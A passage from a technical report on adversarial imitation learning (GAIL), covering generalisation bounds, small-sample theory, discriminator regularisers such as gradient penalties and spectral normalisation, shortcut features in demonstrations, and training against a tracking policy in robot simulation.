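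d_F(ρ_E, ρ_π) ≤ A′ + O( B√(log C / n_eff) + B√(log(1/δ) / n_eff) ) + ε

A′ is the smallest distance between any available policy and the true expert, which is zero if the expert's own policy is available. B is the largest absolute reward, and O(…) means "up to a constant factor". C, the covering number, is the smallest number of functions needed so that every function in F lies within 1/√n_eff of one of them. It serves the same purpose as Rademacher complexity. If ζ were 10, four trajectories of 50 steps would count as only 20 independent pairs.

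Chen and colleagues show that, for a neural network of depth L and width w whose layers can't stretch their inputs, the first term inside O(…) is of order √(w²L/n_eff), apart from a logarithmic factor. With three layers of width 100, w²L is 30,000, so the bound is informative only with tens of thousands of effectively independent pairs, unless the unstated constant is very small.

The theorem also assumes that the expert's behaviour is stationary, meaning its statistics are the same at every step, and that the influence of past steps decays exponentially. Steady walking may come close to meeting these assumptions, but picking up a block does not, because the block's starting position affects the whole episode. A hundred recordings of that task contain only a hundred starting positions, however many camera frames each one has. In the TRAIL experiments, the discriminator memorised these starting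 positions.

Both 2020 papers replace GAIL's cross-entropy loss with the distance d_F, so their results apply to a close variant of GAIL. Zhao presents a similar theorem for bounded classifier losses. Cross-entropy is bounded only if D stays away from 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't cover a saturated discriminator.

### The cost of a small class

Shrinking the discriminator class lowers the sampling error but can leave real mistakes undetected. In the extreme case, the class contains only constant functions. Each constant has the same average under any two distributions, so the distance is always zero and even an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score. The theorem about returns then gives no guarantee for a reward that varies, because no sum of constants can equal it.

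Less extreme classes can also miss large differences. Suppose an expert always steers straight ahead, while the agent steers hard left and hard right equally often. If F contains only linear functions of the steering angle, the distance between expert and agent is zero because their average angles are equal. Adding the square of the angle to F would expose the difference.

*On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) shows that even a very small discriminator class F can in principle detect any difference between two distributions. This holds if weighted sums of the functions in F can approximate any continuous function, as they can when F consists of networks with a single ReLU unit. But the distance measured under such a class may be tiny even when the two distributions are very different.

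They measured the downside of this by comparing two distances. The first uses the single-unit class, and its sampling error shrinks like 1/√n. The second is much more demanding because it uses all functions with values between −1 and 1 and a slope of at most 1. With k input numbers, their bound on this second distance shrinks only like n^(−1/(k+3)), apart from a logarithmic factor. For 20 inputs, halving the bound takes 2²³ (about eight million) times as much data. Training directly on the second distance hardly helps, since its own sampling error shrinks at a similar rate.

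The theorem about returns has the same trade-off. A larger class makes the complexity terms bigger but ‖r‖_F smaller, since a richer set of functions can represent the true reward with smaller coefficients. The best class size depends on the unknown reward, so we can't use the theorem to choose that size.

Experiments give the trade-off some support. Xu, Li and Yu found that GAIL did better with a moderate gradient penalty than with none or a very strong one. Reducing the number of discriminator layers, which should also lower the complexity, had no significant effect. Chen and colleagues compared a full neural-network reward with one in which only the last layer was trainable. The full network scored slightly higher but trained less stably. But they used 500 expert trajectories per task, so their comparison is weak evidence about training with only four trajectories.

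### Why averages do not describe individual states

These bounds all concern differences between averages, and rarely visited states contribute almost nothing to an average. Suppose the expert and the agent both spend one step in 1,000 in some region, such as the middle of a stumble, and the agent does everything wrong there. If the functions take values between −1 and 1, these errors change the distance by at most 0.002. A bound of 0.1 could therefore hold even if the agent did everything wrong in fifty such regions.

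The bounds also describe the finished policy, not the discriminator's output as a reward. Two discriminators that agree on every pair the expert and the agent visit have the same average difference, even if one gives a high reward in an unvisited state and the other a low one. The theorems therefore can't rule out extrapolation errors in unvisited regions. They also don't cover an agent that someone pushes into an unfamiliar state after training, because the occupancy measures assume the usual starting states and no interference.

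Using the term ε also means assuming that training has come close to the best policy, but a flat or misleading reward may prevent this.

### States missing from the demonstrations

GAIL often works with far fewer demonstrations than these bounds require. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation based on the structure of the task rather than a small discriminator class. Its method, TV-AIL, allows every discriminator with values between −1 and 1. It looks for the policy whose state-action frequencies have the smallest total absolute difference from those in the demonstrations, summed over all time steps.

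The analysis covers tasks with a finite number of states, some good and some bad. In a good state, the expert's action earns a reward of 1 and can lead to any good state. Every other action earns nothing and leads to a bad state, from which the learner can't return to a good one. The expert is deterministic, and the learner knows the transition probabilities.

A small example shows how this helps. An episode lasts two steps, and there are two good states, 1 and 2, and one bad state. Episodes start in either good state with equal probability, and the expert's action also leads to either with equal probability. Both recordings start in state 1, and one moves to state 2 for the second step, so neither shows what to do in state 2 at the first step.

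Let β be the probability that the agent takes the expert's action in that missing situation, and suppose it copies the expert everywhere else. At the first step, the total difference is 1 whatever β is, because neither action in state 2 appears in the recordings. At the second step, the agent is in each good state with probability (1 + β)/4 and in the bad state with probability (1 − β)/2. The recordings put one half on each good state, so the difference is

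2 × |(1 + β)/4 − 1/2| + (1 − β)/2 = 1 − β

The total is 2 − β, which is smallest at β = 1. The agent learns the expert's action in a situation that was never demonstrated, because a mistake there would lead to the bad state one step later. A cloned policy that guesses between the two actions makes that mistake in a quarter of episodes and loses an average of 0.5 out of a possible 2.

The immediate comparison treats both actions in the missing state alike, just as a flat reward does, and only the later consequences separate them. Xu and colleagues prove that the same holds for every task of this kind. With at least one recording, the best policy takes the expert's action in every good state at every step except the last, which has no later step to reveal a mistake. The expected loss of return is therefore at most of order

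min{1, √(S/N)}

where S is the number of states and N the number of trajectories. The loss doesn't grow with the length of the episode.

They tested this with a single expert trajectory on a 20-state task and on Hopper. The table shows how far each method's return fell short of the expert's, so a negative number means the agent did better.

| Steps per episode | 20 states: cloning | 20 states: TV-AIL | Hopper: cloning | Hopper: TV-AIL |
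|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.9 | 0.7 | 3 | 16 |
| 500 | 498.9 | 0.7 | 571 | −6 |
| 1,000 | 998.9 | 0.7 | 2,543 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 1,998.9 | 0.7 | 6,241 | −32 |

On the 20-state task, one demonstration gives a very poor estimate of where the expert goes. At 1,000 steps, the total difference between the estimated and true frequencies was 1,895 out of a maximum of 2,000. Standard theory would therefore give no guarantee, yet TV-AIL lost less than one point.

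The assumption about consequences is essential. Xu and colleagues also study tasks in which every action leaves the state unchanged, so a mistake lowers the reward but has no later effect. In these tasks, the loss can grow in proportion to the length of the episode. The agent can make mistakes even in states that appear in the recordings. Suppose two starting states are equally likely, but four of ten recordings start in the first and six in the second. The agent matches the recordings equally well whether it takes the expert's action in the first state every time or only 80% of the time. Cloning would copy the correct action in both states.

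Hopper resembles the favourable tasks because a fall ends the episode, but a slightly wrong torque rarely causes a fall. Xu and colleagues say that their analysis extends to states with several safe actions, provided the reward depends only on the state. The larger limitation is that the bad states in their analysis allow no recovery, so the theorem can't explain how an agent would return to the expert's path after leaving it, only how it can learn to avoid leaving.

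It also doesn't cover how a neural network treats unfamiliar inputs, since the learner handles each state separately. An extension to imperfect training adds an error proportional to ε/c, where c is the smallest probability of getting from one good state to another over any number of steps in an episode. In a continuous space, the chance of reaching any particular state is usually zero, so this guarantee doesn't apply directly.

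### A faster rate for a regularised objective

Most of the general error bounds shrink like 1/√N, where N is the number of demonstrations, so halving the bound takes four times as many demonstrations. At a rate of 1/N, it would take only twice as many.

In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, proved the faster rate for a modified objective. Their algorithm, Dually Regularized AIL, looks for a policy π and a reward r that solve

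max over r, min over π:  J_r(π_E) − J_r(π) − (α/2) Σₜ [ω E_{ρ_E}(r²) + (1 − ω) E_{ρ_π}(r²)]

The sum runs over the time steps of an episode, with the averages taken at each step. J_r(π) is the policy's expected total reward, minus τ times its KL divergence from a fixed reference policy. With a uniform reference policy, the KL term amounts to the entropy bonus in GAIL. The last term penalises large rewards, and ω sets how the penalty is divided between the expert's pairs and the agent's.

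A simplified calculation shows how the penalty can speed up learning. Suppose sampling error makes a pair appear more common in the expert data by a small amount e, and let m be the pair's weight in the penalty. Without the penalty, the best reward for that pair is the maximum, 1, and the error contributes e to the objective. With the penalty, the best reward is e/(αm), and the error contributes e²/(2αm). Since e typically shrinks like 1/√N, the penalty makes this contribution shrink like 1/N instead of 1/√N.

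With K episodes of interaction and N expert trajectories, the bound is of order 1/K + 1/N, apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling both K and N halves the bound, but extra demonstrations alone help little if the agent has had too little practice. The theorem holds for both deterministic and stochastic experts. It requires fixed positive values of α and τ, limited function classes, and a value-function class rich enough to represent every target that the algorithm computes. The number of practice episodes that suffices grows with the fifth power of the episode length, which is far too fast for the guarantee to be useful in a 1,000-step walking task.

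The bound applies to a regularised gap, which is how much the objective could still improve if either the policy or the reward changed while the other stayed fixed. The objective also rewards the policy for staying close to the reference, so a gap of zero doesn't mean perfect imitation. Zhou and colleagues state that their rate doesn't carry over directly to plain imitation error, for which the worst-case rate with stochastic experts is 1/√N. They note that behavioural cloning already achieves 1/N for deterministic experts without interacting with the environment.

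Weakening the regularisation brings the objective closer to plain imitation but makes the bound larger. Suppose, for illustration, that the penalty causes an error proportional to α and the sampling error is proportional to 1/(αN). The sum α + 1/(αN) is smallest at α = 1/√N, where it equals 2/√N, so the total error shrinks at a rate of 1/√N instead of the faster 1/N obtained with a fixed α.

The penalty also does little to shape the reward away from the demonstrations. As Zhou and colleagues point out, it limits the size of the reward but need not make it smooth. With ω = ½ and no other restriction on r, the best reward at each pair is

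r = (2/α) × (ρ_E − ρ_π)/(ρ_E + ρ_π)

If α is 4, every pair that only the agent visits receives a reward of −0.5, however close it is to a demonstration. Pairs that appear in neither the agent's data nor the demonstrations carry no penalty, so their reward is still an extrapolation.

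## Constraining the discriminator network and its training

A penalty on the size of the reward, like the one Zhou and colleagues analyse, still allows the reward to change sharply between neighbouring state-action pairs. Most regularisers used in practice either limit how steeply the discriminator's output can change or keep the discriminator from becoming too confident. Two large experimental studies disagree about whether GAIL needs these regularisers.

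### Limiting the slope

A function is k-Lipschitz if its outputs at any two inputs differ by at most k times the distance between those inputs. If the discriminator's logit is 1-Lipschitz and equals 2 at a recorded pair, it must be at least 1.9 at an agent's pair 0.1 away. A reward peak around a recorded pair therefore falls off gradually, and the agent can increase its reward by moving closer to that pair.

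The gradient penalty encourages this by adding a term to the discriminator's loss:

λ · E[(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − k)²],  with x̂ = εx + (1 − ε)x̃

Here x is an expert pair, x̃ is an agent pair and ε is a random number between 0 and 1, so x̂ is a random point on the line between x and x̃. The term ‖∇D(x̂)‖ is the slope of D at x̂ in its steepest direction, and k is the target slope, usually 1. The penalty applies only at the sampled points, so it does not guarantee any particular slope elsewhere.

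How steep the reward can be depends on whether the penalty applies to the probability D or to the logit. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, apply the penalty to D. If D has a slope of 1 at a point where D = 0.01, the GAIL reward has a slope of 1.01, but the log D reward has a slope of 100. The journal version, Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2022), gives this as a reason why log D did poorly in their tests. Orsini and colleagues penalise the logit instead, which makes the GAIL and log D rewards no steeper than the logit. This may be why log D did almost as well as the logit reward in their study once the agents had absorbing states.

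Blondé and colleagues also compared three places to apply the penalty: along the lines between expert and agent pairs, in a cloud of random noise around expert pairs, and in a similar cloud around agent pairs. They found that penalizing along the lines worked best on all but the easiest task. They argue that this makes the reward rise gradually from the agent's current behaviour to the expert's, and that the lines shorten as the agent improves. However, the noise had a standard deviation of about 3.2 and the observations ranged from −5 to 5, so the two clouds overlapped almost completely. The experiment therefore did not test a penalty confined to the area near the demonstrations.

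Spectral normalisation limits the discriminator's slope everywhere, including in unvisited regions. It divides each weight matrix by the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector. If the activation functions have slopes of at most 1, as ReLU does, the network is 1-Lipschitz.

A discriminator can memorise the expert data even when its slope is limited. Suppose each input consists of 20 independent numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and we have 200 recorded expert pairs. A new expert pair typically lies nearly 4 units from the closest recorded one. If the logit is 2 minus the distance to the closest recorded pair, which is a 1-Lipschitz function, then D is 0.88 on every recorded pair but only about 0.13 on a typical new one, a held-out gap of 0.75. This discriminator has memorised the recordings, but its reward still rises towards them, so the agent has a direction to follow.

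The effect of a slope limit also depends on the units of the inputs. If we multiply every input by ten, the same limit lets the logit change ten times as much between the same two pairs. Orsini and colleagues found that in some environments the best regulariser depended strongly on how they normalised the observations.

### Limiting confidence and slowing training

Mixup trains the discriminator on the same kind of intermediate points as the gradient penalty, but gives them intermediate labels. A point that is a fraction ε of the way from an agent pair to an expert pair has the loss

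−ε log D(x̂) − (1 − ε) log(1 − D(x̂))

which is smallest at D = ε. Along a single line, D should therefore rise steadily from 0 at the agent's end to 1 at the expert's. In a real data set many lines cross, and the network has to fit an average of their labels.

Label smoothing changes the training labels. Blondé and colleagues replaced the expert label of 1 with a random number between 0.7 and 1.2, which averages 0.95. An entropy bonus rewards the discriminator for uncertainty by adding λ(D log D + (1 − D) log(1 − D)) to its loss. The table shows where the logit would settle if it could vary independently for each state-action pair.

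| Training loss | Logit at an expert-only pair | Logit at an agent-only pair |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | rises without limit | falls without limit |
| Expert labels averaging 0.95 | 2.9 | falls without limit |
| Entropy bonus, λ = 0.3 | 3.4 | −3.4 |
| Entropy bonus, λ = 0.03 | 33 | −33 |

Smoothing only the expert labels removes reward spikes but leaves the GAIL reward flat in the agent-only region. The entropy bonus discourages outputs near both 0 and 1, but at λ = 0.03, roughly the best value in Orsini and colleagues' study, D can still come within about 10⁻¹⁴ of either. Neither method forces neighbouring state-action pairs to have similar scores.

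Dropout randomly sets some of the network's inputs or hidden units to zero during training. Orsini and colleagues got the best results when they dropped half of the inputs and three quarters of the hidden units. With half of the inputs dropped, a memorised combination of ten exact input values is fully present in only one training pass out of 1,024 on average. The discriminator therefore has to rely on features it can still detect when much of the input is missing.

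Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, which pulls the logit towards a constant. The best strength in the same study was 10, far above the values usual in supervised learning. At the study's preferred learning rate of 0.00003, a weight halves in about 2,300 updates once the loss stops reinforcing it, so the network gradually loses the distinctions that depended on that weight.

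Smaller networks and lower learning rates restrict the discriminator without changing its loss function. In Orsini and colleagues' experiments, a single hidden layer worked best on all ten tasks. Without a regulariser inside the network, the best learning rate was 0.000001, at least 100 times lower than the best rate for the reinforcement learning algorithm. Their optimiser, Adam, changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate per update, so 100,000 updates at this rate can change a weight by only about 0.1.

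A low learning rate also limits how quickly the reward changes over time, which a slope limit does not. An agent can have trouble learning from a reward that keeps changing, even if it is smooth at every moment. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) tested a GAIL-style method for motion capture and found that rewards varied widely as discriminator training continued, even when the policy stayed fixed.

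### The variational bottleneck

Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, limit how much information about each input reaches the final classification. An encoder E turns the input x into a random code h, drawn from a Gaussian distribution whose mean and variance depend on x. The discriminator then classifies the code. In this report's notation, the objective is

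min over D, E, max over β ≥ 0:  E_{ρ_E}[−log D(h)] + E_{ρ_π}[−log(1 − D(h))] + β(E_m[KL(E(h|x) ‖ N(0, I))] − I_c)

The first two terms are the usual loss, averaged over random codes. In the last term, m is an even mixture of expert and agent data, and N(0, I) is a standard Gaussian that does not depend on the input. The average KL divergence between each code's distribution and that standard one is an upper bound on the information that the codes carry about the inputs. I_c is the information budget. After each discriminator update, β changes by

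β ← max(0, β + α(average KL − I_c))

where α is a step size. If the codes exceed the budget, β rises and the penalty becomes stronger; if they stay below it, β falls.

Telling two equally common classes apart without error takes one bit of information (0.69 nats, the unit used in the formula), so a smaller budget rules out perfect classification. To see the effect on the reward, suppose the code is a single number with a noise variance of 1, centred on μ for expert pairs and −μ for agent pairs. The average KL divergence is μ²/2, so the budget allows μ = √(2I_c). The ideal logit for a code h is 2μh, which gives 4I_c at the expert's centre and −4I_c at the agent's. At these centres, D is 0.88 for the expert and 0.12 for the agent with a budget of 0.5, and 0.60 and 0.40 with a budget of 0.1.

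Adding random noise directly to the inputs is a simpler way to make the two data sets overlap, but Peng and colleagues point out that fixed noise has little effect if the data sets are far apart. Their method instead adds noise to a learned code and can adjust that noise during training. In a test on two Gaussian distributions, a tighter budget produced a more gradual boundary between them. They report that the method taught simulated characters acrobatic skills from motion-capture data about as well as hand-designed rewards did, and that it could also learn from video.

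The budget limits the information in the code, but the encoder can still be a large network that recognises individual recordings. It could memorise the demonstrations and pass on a noisy signal of whether the input is one of them. The bottleneck would then make the discriminator less confident without making it generalise better. Measuring the held-out gap relative to the difference between expert and agent scores would reveal this. Blondé and colleagues left the bottleneck out of their comparison, partly because they considered its effect similar to label smoothing, and Orsini and colleagues did not include it among their regularisers.

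### The case that off-policy GAIL needs a smooth reward

Blondé and colleagues trained an off-policy version of GAIL with a deterministic policy on simulated robots. Each agent learned from at most ten demonstrations, each reduced to about 50 state-action pairs. They set the gradient penalty's k to 1 and λ to 10, and ran every configuration with five base random seeds for a fixed 12 or 48 hours.

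| Discriminator training | Result |
|---|---|
| No regulariser | Almost no reward |
| Spectral normalisation | Slightly better |
| Spectral normalisation and label smoothing | Considerably better, but far below the expert |
| Gradient penalty | Near-expert performance |
| Gradient penalty and label smoothing | Barely better than gradient penalty alone |

The gradient penalty's large advantage did not extend to the easiest task, balancing a double pendulum, and it mostly disappeared with on-policy learning. Agents without the penalty reached their best performance sooner on Ant and HalfCheetah, while the penalty helped on Hopper, Walker2d and especially Humanoid.

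Blondé and colleagues' explanation centres on bootstrapping, in which a value network learns from its own estimate of the next state's value instead of the complete return. They argue that a complete return averages a reward spike with the many ordinary rewards around it, but bootstrapping copies the spike into the value estimate, where a deterministic policy can overfit to it. They were already smoothing the value function by adding noise to the actions in its training targets, but learning was still unstable without the gradient penalty.

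They also analyse how variation in the reward builds up in the value function. Suppose that each step of the environment under the agent's policy multiplies a small difference between two states by at most M, and that the reward changes by at most δ per unit of difference. After k steps, the states differ by up to Mᵏ per unit of initial difference. The slope of the value function is therefore at most

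δ(1 + γM + γ²M² + …)

With a discount factor of 0.99, the sum over 100 steps is 9.2δ for M = 0.9, 63δ for M = 1 and about 1,190δ for M = 1.05. A steep reward is therefore most dangerous in tasks where small differences grow over time, such as balancing.

Blondé and colleagues publish a different, incorrect formula. For an infinitely long task, they give a limit of δ/√(1 − γ²C), where C depends on how strongly the environment and the policy amplify differences. For a one-dimensional state that never changes, a constant policy and a reward of δ times the state, the true slope of the value function is δ/(1 − γ), or 100δ at γ = 0.99, but their formula gives a limit of 7.1δ. The error comes from bounding the squared length of a sum of vectors by the sum of their squared lengths, which is invalid when the vectors point the same way.

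The corrected bound still supports the concern about compounding, but as an upper bound, it cannot prove that smoothness is necessary. A steep reward may produce a harmless value function if its peaks are rare or the dynamics shrink differences between states.

Measurements of D's slope at the actions the trained agents chose give more direct evidence. With the penalty on the lines between the data sets, the slope stayed at or below the target almost everywhere. Without a penalty it was usually above the target, and with penalties in the noise clouds the results fell in between. Steeper slopes correlated with lower returns, but the penalty also changes other aspects of training, so this does not establish that the slope itself caused the difference.

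### Why a larger study disagreed

Orsini and colleagues used 11 demonstrations for each of ten tasks, five with simulated robots and five with a robotic hand. As in the earlier experiments, they kept only every twentieth state-action pair. They sampled dozens of settings at random and compared the regularisers by their 95th-percentile performance, which approximates the best result from about 13 tuning attempts.

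Spectral normalisation performed best overall. The gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay were about equal and only slightly worse. In a follow-up with 30 random seeds, regularisation made little or no difference on the four easiest tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant), where agents did very well without it. It helped more on Humanoid and the hand tasks. Blondé and colleagues had used the same four robots, so task difficulty alone cannot explain the disagreement.

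Hyperparameter tuning probably explains much of the variation in results. In Orsini and colleagues' first sweep, which included many poor settings, the 90th-percentile agent on Ant reached 18% of the expert's score. After they removed the poor settings, it reached 90%. On Humanoid, the same measure rose only from 6% to 51%. One configuration that fails without a gradient penalty is therefore weak evidence that every such configuration would fail, especially on the easier robots.

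The learning rate is a likely reason the results differ. Discriminators without an internal regulariser did much better at very low rates, whereas those with spectral normalisation, a gradient penalty, dropout or weight decay were less sensitive to the rate. A learning rate chosen with the gradient penalty on may therefore be far too high once the penalty is removed. The studies also differed in policy type, as the best configuration in the large study used a stochastic policy, while Blondé and colleagues used a deterministic one. Deterministic policies failed more often in the 2023 experiments on gradient explosion by Wang, Zhu and colleagues.

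In their 2022 reply, Blondé and colleagues argue that dropout, weight decay and Mixup also encourage smoothness indirectly. This could explain why those methods work about as well as a gradient penalty, but not why agents succeeded with no regulariser. A very low learning rate might keep the discriminator smooth too, since its weights stay near their small starting values. Measuring the slopes of successful unregularised discriminators would test this. Well-tuned agents can do without an explicit regulariser on the easier tasks, but it is not yet known whether they can succeed with a steep reward.

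Regularisers may rank differently on other kinds of task. Spectral normalisation performed best in the large robot study, but in the arcade-game experiments by Chirra and colleagues, agents trained with the GAIL reward had their lowest average score with it.

### Human demonstrations

Orsini and colleagues compared human and synthetic demonstrations on two of the hand tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail. Agents trained on human demonstrations benefited more from regularisation than those trained on synthetic ones, and did better with smaller discriminators and lower discriminator learning rates. The best regulariser on these tasks was a positive-unlabelled loss, which treats some of the agent's data as possible expert behaviour.

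Orsini and colleagues suggest that people's idiosyncrasies are easier to overfit than those of a trained policy. A person may pause to think before acting, choose differently in the same situation or rely on memory. The human demonstrations also varied in length because people decided when a task was finished. Some lasted more than 200 steps, while every agent episode lasted exactly 200. The agent therefore may not have been able to match the human state distribution even with perfect control. The discriminator also did better without access to the actions, perhaps because the agent had to make similar movements at a different speed.

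Two tasks are too few to establish a general rule, and the measure of success complicates the comparison. Orsini and colleagues scored agents by the task's true reward, scaled so that the demonstrators' average is 1. The best agents scored 3.7 on the door task and 5.6 on the hammer task, well above the people they were supposed to imitate. Some of the hammer demonstrations were probably failures, so regularisation may have helped partly by keeping the agent from copying poor demonstrations too closely. That would improve task performance without making the imitation more accurate.

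### Regularising towards a density estimate

In *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (May 2026), Yoon and Seo tested another kind of regulariser in a different setting. Their discriminator compares expert data with supplementary data of unknown quality, such as recordings from novices or partly trained agents. Its output, D, sets how strongly behavioural cloning copies each recorded action, through the weight D/(1 − D), rather than serving as a reward for reinforcement learning.

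The regulariser pulls the discriminator towards a separate estimate of the density ratio:

λ · E[(D(s,a) − p_E(s,a)/(p_E(s,a) + p_S(s,a)))²]

Here p_E and p_S are estimated densities of the expert and supplementary data. Yoon and Seo compute each one by multiplying a cloned policy's probability for the action by a density for the state, which they model as a mixture of Gaussians. They reduce λ during training because the estimate is most useful before the discriminator has learned much.

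With 10,000 expert samples and no noise added to the environment, the regulariser improved cloning on all four robots. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 100.

| Robot | Without the regulariser | With the regulariser |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 82.5 | 88.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Walker2d | 73.9 | 78.4 |
| Ant | 66.8 | 71.4 |

The gains of three to six points suggest that a density model can help a discriminator when expert data are scarce relative to other data. The method is motivated partly by the claim that a large supplementary data set biases the decision boundary, but drawing equal-sized batches from both sources would correct that bias more simply. The density model is also trained on the same expert samples as the discriminator, so it can overfit them too.

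Yoon and Seo also report that their full method adapted to noisy environments better than GAIL, even when both started from the same policy and discriminator. This comparison does not isolate the regulariser's effect, because their method also updated the policy through cloning, while GAIL used reinforcement learning. It is therefore unknown whether the density target would improve a GAIL reward. The agent's distribution changes throughout GAIL training, so its density model would also need repeated updates.

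### A smooth reward can depend on the wrong feature

A slope limit restricts how quickly the discriminator's output changes with its input, but it applies equally to changes that matter for the task and changes that don't. In images, it can even favour irrelevant features because they often affect more pixels. Suppose lifting a small block changes 50 pixels by 0.5 each, while a different gripper colour changes 400 pixels by the same amount. These changes move the image by Euclidean distances of about 3.5 and 10, so a 1-Lipschitz logit can change nearly three times as much with the gripper's colour as with the block's position.

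The variational bottleneck has a similar weakness. Whether the gripper is light or dark takes at most one bit to encode and may separate the two data sets almost perfectly, so the discriminator can use it efficiently even when the bottleneck lets little information through. A tighter bottleneck would make the discriminator less confident but could leave the gripper as its main evidence. In the TRAIL experiments, spectral normalisation also failed to stop the discriminator from using irrelevant blocks.

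*DecompGAIL* (2025) reports the same limitation in simulated traffic. Its baseline discriminator scored a vehicle's behaviour together with interactions among neighbouring vehicles and between those vehicles and the road. Gradient penalties improved the baseline modestly, mainly by making its scores less variable, but these irrelevant interactions could still distort the scores. The proposed method, which separates the relevant interactions from the irrelevant ones, did significantly better without a gradient penalty.

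Adding the penalty to that method made the traffic less realistic overall, although the vehicles' motion improved slightly. The paper attributes this to events such as collisions and driving off the road, where a small change in position makes a large difference. For example, moving a car a few centimetres can turn a near miss into a collision. A discriminator that must give similar scores to similar positions has difficulty distinguishing these cases unless its inputs explicitly indicate contact.

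Even a relevant feature may not be enough to produce a good reward. In a robotic Klask experiment by Sohm and colleagues, the discriminator learned that closeness to the ball is typical of the expert, yet the agent played poorly. Staying close to the ball is useful, but scoring also depends on where and how the peg strikes it. The discriminator saw only one moment of play at a time, and they suggest giving it a history of observations. They also note that the expert's training reward included a term for staying close to the ball. A discriminator could therefore help people find useful terms for a hand-designed reward even when its output is a poor reward.

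## Changing the samples the discriminator is trained on

Regularisation limits how a discriminator uses its training data, but the data themselves can make the classification too easy. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) proves that a perfect discriminator exists whenever two distributions occupy separate regions of the input space. In its experiments, new discriminators trained against a fixed image generator sometimes reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 50 updates. Discriminators reached 100% accuracy even when the generator's images were already very good.

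Adding noise to both data sets makes them overlap. Suppose expert and agent samples lie a distance of 1 apart, and we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each. The ideal discriminator's average logit is then 1/σ² higher for expert samples than for agent samples, a gap of 100 at σ = 0.1 but only 1 at σ = 1. *On Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Training with Noise* (2019) notes that in image generation, noisy training data lead to blurry images, and the original instability can return as the noise shrinks to zero.

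The methods below broaden the set of expert samples or stop treating every agent sample as a failure. Image augmentation and TRAIL's constraining sets also change the discriminator's data, but they work by hiding irrelevant features or making the discriminator unlearn them.

### Physically impossible demonstrations

People and robots differ in limb length, joints and weight, so researchers must convert motion-capture data before a humanoid robot can imitate it. This conversion, called retargeting, often matches body positions without accounting for forces. *OmniRetarget* (2025) tested several widely used retargeting programs and found that all of them often let bodies pass through objects or the ground, and let feet slide when they should stay still. *ReActor* (2026) found ground-contact errors in both of the newer methods it tested, and avoids them by simulating contact during the conversion.

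These errors are shortcut features. A physics simulator largely prevents the agent's feet from sinking into the floor, so a discriminator that receives foot heights can tell that a frame with a foot 1 cm below ground is recorded, however well the agent moves.

Most evidence about the harm comes from tracking policies, which earn reward for following a recording frame by frame. *Retargeting Matters* (2025) reports that such policies could learn most motions, but that foot penetration, self-intersection and sudden jumps in velocity made a few difficult or impossible to learn. In the *OmniRetarget* tests, policies trained on its cleaner motions succeeded over 10% more often than those trained on the alternatives. *PHUMA* (2025) found that faithfulness to the original motion mattered most, and that once it was high enough, reducing penetration and sliding made little further difference.

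A discriminator may be more sensitive to these errors than a tracking policy. A typical tracking reward for body position is exp(−(e/0.3)²), where e is the error in metres. A 1 cm error lowers this reward by only 0.1%, but may be enough for a discriminator to identify the recording.

### Training against a robot that follows the recording

*PDM* uses motion performed by a simulated robot as demonstrations, instead of the retargeted recordings. Its method, Parallel-Policy Distribution Matching, trains two policies at the same time in the same simulator. One, the tracker, receives the recording as an input and earns reward for following it. The other, the agent, never receives the recording. It earns one reward for its task, such as climbing onto a box, and another from the discriminator, which learns to tell the agent's states from the tracker's.

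Both policies obey the same physics, so the discriminator can no longer identify the expert by its impossible contacts. It also receives new expert samples throughout training, which are harder to memorise than a fixed set. When the policies were being prepared for a physical robot, the simulator pushed both at random every one to three seconds, so the tracker's data probably included small recoveries that the recordings lacked.

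The paper compares PDM with adversarial motion priors (AMP), a GAIL-style method whose discriminator scores short stretches of motion. It also tests AMP-Rollout, which trains a tracker, records it once without action noise, and uses the recording as a fixed demonstration. The comparison covers 12 motion clips on three simulated bodies, with three random seeds per method and clip. In the table, the logit gap is the average expert logit minus the average agent logit.

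| Method | Expert samples | Lower tracking error than AMP | Smaller logit gap than AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP | Retargeted recording | – | – |
| AMP-Rollout | Fixed recording of a trained tracker | 6 of 12 clips | 10 of 12 clips |
| PDM | Fresh, noisy rollouts of a tracker | 7 of 12 clips | 12 of 12 clips |

PDM tracked better than AMP on seven of the twelve clips. This is weak evidence that PDM is better, because it would win at least seven clips 39% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The size of the improvement is more informative. Both alternatives to AMP reduced the error most on cartwheels and kick combinations, where AMP-Rollout did best. On the running and walking clips for two of the bodies, AMP did as well as AMP-Rollout or better. The paper's explanation is that the robot could already perform the retargeted versions of these simpler motions.

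The logit gaps need more cautious interpretation because each method trains its own discriminator on its own data. The paper therefore treats them as a sign of overall trends, not as a strict ranking. It also does not score held-out expert samples, so a smaller gap could mean less memorisation, closer imitation or a less capable discriminator.

### How much noise the expert should have

To isolate the effect of noise, the researchers used the same well-trained tracker for a running clip and varied only the standard deviation of the noise in its actions. The agent's own noise stayed at 0.05.

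The middle column below gives the ideal logit gap for a simplified case in which the discriminator receives a single number. The agent's and tracker's numbers have the same mean. The agent's standard deviation is 0.05, and the tracker's is listed in the first column.

| Tracker's noise | Ideal gap from noise alone | Result in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | Logits approached each other, then separated as in AMP |
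| 0.01 | 11.5 | Logits stayed closer together |
| 0.02 | 2.2 | Closer still |
| 0.03 | 0.6 | Lowest tracking error for the agent |
| 0.05 | 0 | Discriminator loss near 0.69, but higher tracking error |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | Tracker failed every time; loss similar to that at 0.03 |

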